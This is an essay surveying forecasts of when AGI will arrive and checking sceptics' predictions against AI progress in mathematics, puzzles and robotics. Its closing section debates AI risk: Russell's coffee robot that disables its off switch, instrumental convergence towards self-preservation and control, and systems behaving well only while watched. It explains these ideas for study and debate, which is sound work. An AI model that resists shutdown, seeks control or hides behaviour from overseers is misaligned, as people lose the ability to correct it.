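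The forecast date depends on when most of the panel agrees that a system meets the definition, as well as on when that system is built. If agreement took five years, the forecast date would be five years after the system was built.

The wording of a question can matter even more for unlikely events than for dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median respondent said 5% when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of 1 in some number and listed the odds of other events as examples, the answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The panel's AGI question gives no such examples, but the gap is a reason to treat any single figure with caution.

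Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates. In 2020 its forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the median was 2033, two years later than the median a year earlier. Later in 2026, but before METR's report, the median was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036, based on predictions from about 1,900 people. Like Kokotajlo's dates, the forecast had moved later for a while and then earlier.

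Metaculus and the institute's panel use different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about 20 years. The Metaculus definition includes some robotic skill, which should make the date later, but leaves out the ability to carry out long projects, which should make it earlier. Metaculus also seems to attract more forecasters who are unusually interested in AI than the panel does.

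Experts on the institute's panel have expected several nearer-term advances too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 24 minutes. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

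The panel has also been divided. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Marcus reported in November 2026 that Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help.

Ben Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in 6 months took between 6 and 18 months.

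There is weaker evidence that the panel's AGI date is also too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well, with the second group doing slightly better. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how much real work a system with those scores can do. For example, a model could pass every programming test and still be unable to run a software project for six months.

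### The public

The public generally expects slower progress than experts do. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The institute also asked all three groups how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating among people who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the other two groups widened.

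American adults surveyed by the Sentience Institute in 2023 gave a median forecast of five years for when AI would be sentient, meaning able to have experiences. Experts disagree about whether a machine could be sentient at all. The forecast is poor evidence that the public expects AGI soon, because someone might easily think that a chatbot which talks about its feelings is nearly sentient, and also doubt that it will soon be able to do a day's work unaided.

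### Have "long" timelines become short?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the whole range of opinion has shifted. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, compared the debate in April 2025 with the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines used to argue that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, so preparations should begin. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign it would arrive in the next 30 years, so preparing would be a waste of effort. Toner mentions a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

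She observed that by 2025 many of those who had argued for long timelines were saying that human-level AI was 10 or 20 years away. Ten years earlier, that would have been the view of someone calling for urgent preparation. If she is right, the sceptics have conceded most of what they used to dispute.

One reader objected that this was true only of people in technology circles. Somebody had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered, "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may have been unaware of what the latest models could do, though people in technology may also not know how hard physics is.

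To test Toner's claim, the table lists dates from safety researchers, sceptics, a company head and the surveys, earliest first. It also includes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whom the Forethought essay uses as an example of someone with long timelines.

| Who | Group | What they expect | Date | Said in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Safety researchers | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
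| AI Futures Project | Safety researchers | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Company head | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028–2029 | October 2026 |
| François Chollet | Sceptic | AGI | Around 2030 | 2025 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting site | AGI, including some robotic skill | Median November 2030 | 2026 |
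| Geoffrey Hinton | Worried about AI's dangers | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 | 2023 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Sceptic | AGI | Around 2035 | October 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Sceptic | Human-level AI | Within ten years, so by January 2036 | January 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | Sceptic | AGI | Possibly by 2036, but not in 2027 | May and December 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Worried about AI's dangers | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | 2026 |
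| Ege Erdil | Long timelines | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI researchers | Full automation of every occupation | Median 2116 | 2023 |
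| Rodney Brooks | Sceptic | AGI | 50% chance by 2200 | 2018 |

Toner's claim fits most of the well-known sceptics. Chollet, Karpathy, LeCun and Marcus all allow for AGI within about a decade and give earlier dates than Ord. Brooks is the exception, but he gave his date in 2018. The claim fits the surveyed experts less well, because their median dates are mostly later than those of the people newspapers call sceptics.

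Even so, the panel's headline date of 2050 is only 24 years away, too soon to have counted as long under the old 30-year standard. Its overall median of around 2057 would just have qualified, at about 31 years.

Several people in the table agree more than their dates suggest, because they emphasise different parts of similar forecasts. Ord's forecast, for example, gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a median arrival time of 12 years. An activist might accurately quote the first figure to show that AI is dangerously close, and a cautious economist might just as accurately quote the second to show that there is still time.

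People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how quickly its effects will follow. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argues that many people who don't worry about catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She suggests asking what would happen if AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics. Of two people who both expect AGI in 2028, one might think those fields would advance twice as fast as before and the other fifty times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on slow adoption puts them closer to the first view.

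Until early 2026 the longest and shortest timelines were moving closer together. Since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast had shifted later and Erdil's earlier. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts was about four years away, and LeCun's outer date was ten years away. By November the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that such AI would arrive within about 14 months, while LeCun's outer date was still more than nine years off. The gap widened because the forecasters had moved their dates earlier and LeCun had not announced a new one.

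Marcus's number one prediction is that AGI will not arrive in 2027, while members of the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance that something he would find hard not to call AGI will arrive by the end of that year. If it does, Marcus will have been plainly wrong, but a miss would count only modestly against the group, because even its most confident member left a 35% chance of one.

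## How the sceptics' predictions have fared

None of the dates that leading sceptics have given for AGI has arrived, so it is too early to judge those forecasts. But sceptics have also made narrower predictions about what AI would fail to do, and several can now be checked. By December 2026, their predictions about robots and cars had mostly held up, but some about language, puzzles and mathematics had failed, a few of them within two years.

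### LeCun's table and the end of LLMs

In January 2022 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there were things no machine could learn from text. His example was that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" was "never gonna learn about this".

The prediction failed about 14 months later. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer questions like this easily, and so can today's leading chatbots. LeCun was probably right that few people had written the fact down, but a model can infer it from other text. Many stories describe waiters who carry trays of glasses across a room and then hand out the glasses, which makes sense only if the glasses moved with the tray.

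GPT-4 is an imperfect test of his claim, because OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text. Later models may also have read about his example, which became well known. *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer To Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) describes another example, in which somebody holding a sheet of paper with both hands lets go with one, and the paper moves towards the other. ChatGPT got this wrong. LeCun said he could come up with "a huge stack of similar situations" that no text described. It has since become much harder to invent a simple question of this kind that the leading models get wrong.

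LeCun now puts more weight on data from sensors. In Paris in July 2026, he agreed that LLMs could pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and other signals from industry, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). This claim is narrower than his 2022 one, since a model can explain what happens to a cup on a moving table without being able to move the table.

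LeCun has also predicted when people will stop relying on LLMs. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected something new to emerge within three to five years, or between January 2028 and January 2030, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying of LLMs that after that, "Nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. Three months later he told Newsweek that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years, or by April 2030. *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), which reprints part of the interview, shows that this prediction depended on his colleagues making their own method work within three to five years.

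A prediction of "within five years" can never be proved wrong if it is renewed every year, so it is fairest to judge LeCun by the dates he gave at Davos. LLMs were still the central component of the leading AI systems in December 2026, but less than two of the five years had passed, so this does not yet refute him.

LeCun also predicted in a May 2026 podcast that the industry would recognise the change of approach by early 2027, according to the summary in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. This prediction will almost certainly fail if it means that the largest AI companies will turn away from LLMs. If it means only that some investors and engineers will take world models seriously, it had already come true when AMI raised its first billion dollars.

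### Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has agreed to a much more exact test, a bet made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks: four they would expect of ordinary adults, two of experts and four of only the most capable people.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who cared only about the money would have to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. (Each man has also promised to donate his own stake if he wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes.)

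A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using up to about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but by December that was too low. The tenth task is to translate proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents directed by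 its staff took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages.

The bet is a different challenge because a system must succeed with all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. But each paper would be far shorter than the classification, and would use only theorems that are already in formal libraries or could be found with a little more reading.

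Two other tasks require writing without invented facts or legal cases, and models differ widely in how often they make things up. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier the firm had measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models were answering from memory, but a system for writing legal briefs could look up every case in a database before it finished.

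The last column of the table is a rough judgement of each task as things stood in December 2026. The judges may well disagree.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including plot twists and when to laugh | Models can discuss plots and characters, but a sense of when to laugh is hard to test | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Models can take in a whole novel and explain the characters' motives | Probably |
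| Write short biographies and obituaries to New York Times standard, with no invented facts | The prose is within reach, but invented facts remain a problem | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Models do very well at simple unfamiliar games, less certainly at large commercial ones | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check each citation | Close |
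| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert | Agents write longer programs than this, but not reliably without bugs | Not yet |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | None known | No |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | None known | No |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Models have solved famous problems in mathematics, which may or may not count | Arguable |
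| Turn proofs from the literature into a checkable form | Agents have done so for two of the hardest proofs in mathematics | Very probably |

Marcus could still win. If AI fails at both the book and the screenplay, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight other tasks. Even if AI had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed at all eight only 43% of the time. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

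Marcus could win the bet even if AI far surpassed most people at these tasks. The median person could do at most the four ordinary ones, and Brundage would lose even if an AI managed seven.

### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet designs his ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the second version, a puzzle might include a small key in which a shape with one hole is blue and a shape with two holes is red. The rest of the grid contains grey shapes. The system has to work out from a few solved examples that it should count the holes in each grey shape and colour it to match the key.

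When o3 did well on the first version of the ARC-AGI test in December 2024, ARC Prize expected it to score below 30% on the second, while a smart person would still get over 95%. This prediction was right. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. But people's advantage over AI on the second version lasted only about another year and a half, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

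The third version consists of small games. A player might see a patterned block, a door and some buttons, with no instructions. By pressing the buttons, the player learns that some move the block and another changes its pattern. Eventually the player works out that the door opens only when the block's pattern matches the door's. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1%.

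| Test | Model and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping its earlier reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% |
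| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% |

The November scores come from two of Mowshowitz's newsletters, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

The set-up made a difference of 37 percentage points in September and 30 in November. The September results suggest that Astra did worse on the standard set-up largely because it could not remember its earlier reasoning. A sceptic could object that developers should not tailor the conditions of a test meant to measure how well a system adapts. But remembering one's reasoning is hardly a trick for winning these games, since a person who forgot after every move why they had made it would do badly too.

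Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That hasn't happened, if only because many physical chores still qualify. But AI has beaten each new set of his puzzles faster than the one before. The first took about five years, the second under two and the third about eight months, if the adapted set-up counts.

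### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped to clarify the tenth task in Marcus's bet, lost a bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. He made the bet after complaining online in March 2025 about exaggerated claims for AI, and had conceded by August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports.

The next month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can ever break down. The solution shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the solution is 166 pages long and that the computing cost at least $15 million.

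People made crucial contributions to that result. Everyone involved agrees that it built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, disagree about how much of the rest came from him and Alpöge.

Marcus's main reservation about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also about human help. On 22 November he argued that the proof had depended on months of guidance from Alpöge and on a program that checks proofs. His objection about human guidance doesn't seem to apply to a result Anthropic posted ten days later.

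The result settles the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions must similarly map some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that an internal Anthropic model found an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Claude signed the five-page paper presenting the result.

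People presumably still chose the problem, but the model found the argument. The proof is short enough for a specialist to check by reading, so confidence in it doesn't depend on software alone. Marcus's point about proof checkers still holds in a weaker form, because automatic checking may be how the model became so good at mathematics.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, looked beyond single results, which could be luck, to the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. It found that 32 of them had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which might take only a very long search to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

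### Robots and cars

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Most give an earliest date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared several more of them safe before their dates arrived. The table shows the predictions most relevant to AI.

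| Prediction | Earliest date | Position in summer 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A robot that helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one of the tasks |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
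| A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |

These are good predictions, especially as many readers in 2018 thought he was far too pessimistic. But a prediction like "not before 2028" is easier to get right than one that also gives a latest date, because any delay confirms it.

Brooks also scores himself generously in places. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts this as fulfilled by LLMs, although they are an example of deep learning. He also said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco arguably already fits that description.

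He disagrees because Waymo's cars rely on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and the company pays casual workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but many stopped to ask a person for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on motorways after several safety incidents.

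Even so, given Waymo's growth, Brooks's forecast looks only narrowly right. If Waymo reached ten cities in 2026 and kept doubling every year, it would pass 50 in 2029, a year after his earliest date. That would do little to support his much later date for AGI.

Robots are further behind. Brown University reported that LeCun, speaking there in April 2026, called today's AI "completely helpless" in the physical world. Later results show that this was an exaggeration. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

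A robot that succeeds 96% of the time has about a 13% chance of completing 50 operations without a mistake. In a factory, someone can put a fallen part back, but a robot that lifts an old person out of bed needs to be far more reliable, and to work in a room nobody has arranged for it. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, complains that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear floors and nobody else around.

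He predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, human-level AI as LeCun defines it will probably not arrive by LeCun's ten-year date.

### Is progress fast only where answers can be checked?

Many sceptics now explain this uneven record by saying that AI advances quickly only where a computer can check its answers. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, since computers can check mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI puzzles have definite solutions, but nobody has an automatic test for a great novel. Of the tasks in Marcus's bet, AI has done best at turning proofs into checkable form and worst at writing books and screenplays.

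But being able to check an answer isn't enough. Robots still learn slowly, even though anyone can see whether a car part has landed in the right box. Owen and Bye's agents recovered only 15% of the gains from a new training technique, although an experiment shows whether a technique helps. Models still invent court cases, even though checking whether a case exists takes seconds.

The cost and speed of checking seem to matter at least as much. If each attempt takes a minute, 1,000 copies of a programming agent can make 1.44 million attempts in a day. A laboratory with 100 robot arms could make 144,000 if no arm broke and someone kept resetting the objects, while a drug trial may take years to produce one result.

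AI has also improved at tasks that computers can't mark reliably, such as conversation and translation, by learning from vast amounts of human writing and from people's ratings. So progress can be fast without reliable automatic marking if good examples are plentiful. It is likely to be slowest where both are scarce, as in running a company or caring for a patient at home.

The date of AGI depends most on how far skills learned with a checker carry over to work without one. The humanoid test suggests some carry-over, because Astra, a general-purpose language model, completed most of its attempts at controlling a body. Nobody has shown the same for long, open-ended projects. If the carry-over is weak, AI could solve most of the famous problems in mathematics and still manage projects badly.

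### Forecasts that came too early

Believers in AI have missed their dates too. In April 2024, Musk forecast AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Three months after that deadline, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 games that people could solve, so he was plainly wrong. Marcus had challenged the forecast straight away in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the bet to $10 million, but Musk did not respond.

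AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent forecasts by September and marked only one correct. The four misses were a forecast by Musk, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and one Hinton made in 2016. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023.

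Five forecasts are too few to support a general rule, particularly as the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Its verdict on Hinton also mixes up his advice with his forecast that software would become better at reading scans. The rising number of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but hospitals might have kept hiring them even if the forecast had come true, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

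The forecast the ledger marks correct was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 by solving five of the six problems. The ledger credits the forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superintelligence. In his bet with Christiano, though, Yudkowsky had said only that such a result was more likely than Christiano thought, not that it would happen.

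### Aaronson and Hofstadter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in September 2026 that he had been wrong about AI. He wrote that twenty years earlier, sceptical academics like him said there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved great mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems.

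Aaronson thinks that these signs have now appeared, and that anyone who held the old sceptical position should revise it. He says he is asking people to believe only "the front-page news". He concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and complains about people who dismiss each new achievement and say they will take notice only of the next one.

His argument is persuasive because it judges AI by signs that sceptics themselves chose. But he is relying on his memory of what people used to say, and they might remember attaching more conditions. LeCun and Marcus also set different tests, and solving Navier–Stokes doesn't meet LeCun's because he had already made an exception for mathematics.

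Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who supervised Mitchell's doctorate, changed his mind three years before Aaronson. He predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. The answer was October 2016, and Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

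About a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, he said in a podcast interview that the progress of LLMs had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and that AI might soon leave people far behind. He had always thought that machines could be intelligent in principle, but he now expected it sooner and thought a simpler method might be enough.

Aaronson goes further in one way, writing that the "Singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence, has already begun. But he adds that it is "wildly unevenly distributed" and that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

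## Why sceptics and safety researchers disagree about the danger

LeCun and Hinton have given similar dates for machines that match or surpass people, but they disagree about what such machines would do. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun thought AI was about as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity. One of his opponents, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, put the chance above 10%, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Tegmark took the asteroid risk to be 1 in 100 million, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million.

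LeCun is confident for four main reasons. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, engineers can build systems that pursue set goals within fixed limits, progress will be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, and today's systems are too weak to threaten humanity. Much of the argument is about whether the limits can work perfectly, because if they did, he would hardly need the other three reasons.

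### Wanting power and needing it

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a September 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that evolution had built this drive into social species such as baboons, chimpanzees and wolves. Orangutans are almost as smart as people, he said, but they are not social and don't have the drive. He told Griffiths (2023), who moderated the Toronto debate, that people who want to be leaders are generally not the smartest.

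When LeCun shared the article online, Stuart Russell replied with an example that involves no such drive. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 5%. The robot can expect 0.95 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses it. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were any other number above zero.

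Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Bengio told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal, and that it can lead an AI to need control of its surroundings, perhaps by pleasing or fooling people. Hinton went further in September 2026, saying that an AI much smarter than people will often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

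Zador agreed that disabling the person solved Russell's problem, but thought the solution was unnatural, like answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638. In the real world, a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. If an attack had a 20% chance of ending in the robot's destruction, the robot could expect only 0.8 points from attacking, and would do better to leave the person alone.

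This is a good objection to the coffee robot, but it is less reassuring about more capable machines. Once the chance of a failed attack falls below 5%, pressing the button is the better choice again. A machine could therefore behave well for years because it was weak, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do when it was stronger.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off. That is true of a task with a clear end, but it would not apply to a system that a company had told to keep increasing its profits. He also argued that intermediate goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since orangutans would otherwise try to dominate too.

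Orangutans do show that a creature can be intelligent without seeking power. They are also endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests, although hardly anyone set out to dominate them. Tegmark told Griffiths that people have usually driven other species to extinction as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down rainforest for money.

### Goals with brakes

LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that LLMs are not controllable. He told Griffiths that they are "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that more controllable systems would replace them within five years (by June 2028). He instead wants planning systems, which he calls "objective-driven", that would have guardrails built into their objective. One guardrail might be to obey people, and another to disobey a person whose order would hurt somebody else.

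A guardrail would solve the problem of the coffee robot. If the robot's designers subtract 10 points for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −9 and leaving the person alone is worth 0.95. LeCun said that leaving out such guardrails would be like building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid.

Designers have to think of everything that could go wrong, which is difficult. A robot that loses points for harming people might still lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach its off switch. The designers could forbid that too, but they would always have to anticipate the next workaround.

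Russell's real-world example was Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, said that the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, because people had noticed the side effects and changed the objective, just as they change laws that have bad side effects. Both descriptions are accurate, but the important question for the future is whether people could still change the objective of a system clever enough to anticipate the attempt.

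Better understanding would not be enough to make a machine safe. Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people. To be safe, it would also have to care about what that person wanted. Hinton says that, at present, these systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have been given.

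Russell's own solution, set out in *Human Compatible*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10 points to its owner, and the owner knows which it is. If the robot simply acts, it averages 0 points. If it lets the owner switch it off when the action is bad, it gets 10 points half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is good, or if the owner often makes mistakes. Bengio said in the 2019 exchange that he liked this approach.

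LeCun also pointed out that engineers can directly change a machine's objective, whereas parents and governments can only influence people through education and laws. He thought that if a machine did become dangerous, a second machine with similar computing power, designed solely to stop it, would win because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador proposed robots that would protect people from other robots, an idea Russell called "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that such robots would carry weapons and could have faulty goals of their own.

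Bengio thought part of the disagreement might be about how much risk is acceptable. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected death toll of eight million. And if each new system had an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the first 700 was unsafe.

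### Learning from mistakes

LeCun's favourite comparison is with turbojets, which carry people halfway around the world on two engines. He told Fridman that engineers made them reliable through decades of small improvements, without any mathematical proof that they were safe. He expects developers to improve AI the same way, working up from systems about as intelligent as a cat and correcting the guardrails whenever a system does something unexpected. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. 박 reports that in October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

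The comparison works well for visible faults. Inspectors can find a cracked turbine blade, and even after the worst air crash, engineers are still alive to study the wreckage. But an AI system that behaved well only while people were watching would pass its tests, and its first visible failure might be very large. Bengio said in 2019 that as machines and organisations become more powerful, each mistake in their goals does more harm and leaves less time to react.

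Gradual progress can also be too fast. If developers need two years to understand a new kind of fault and release a stronger model every six months, they will have released four more models by the time they understand it. Those who expect AI to take over much of AI research, such as the AI Futures Project, think stronger models will come even faster.

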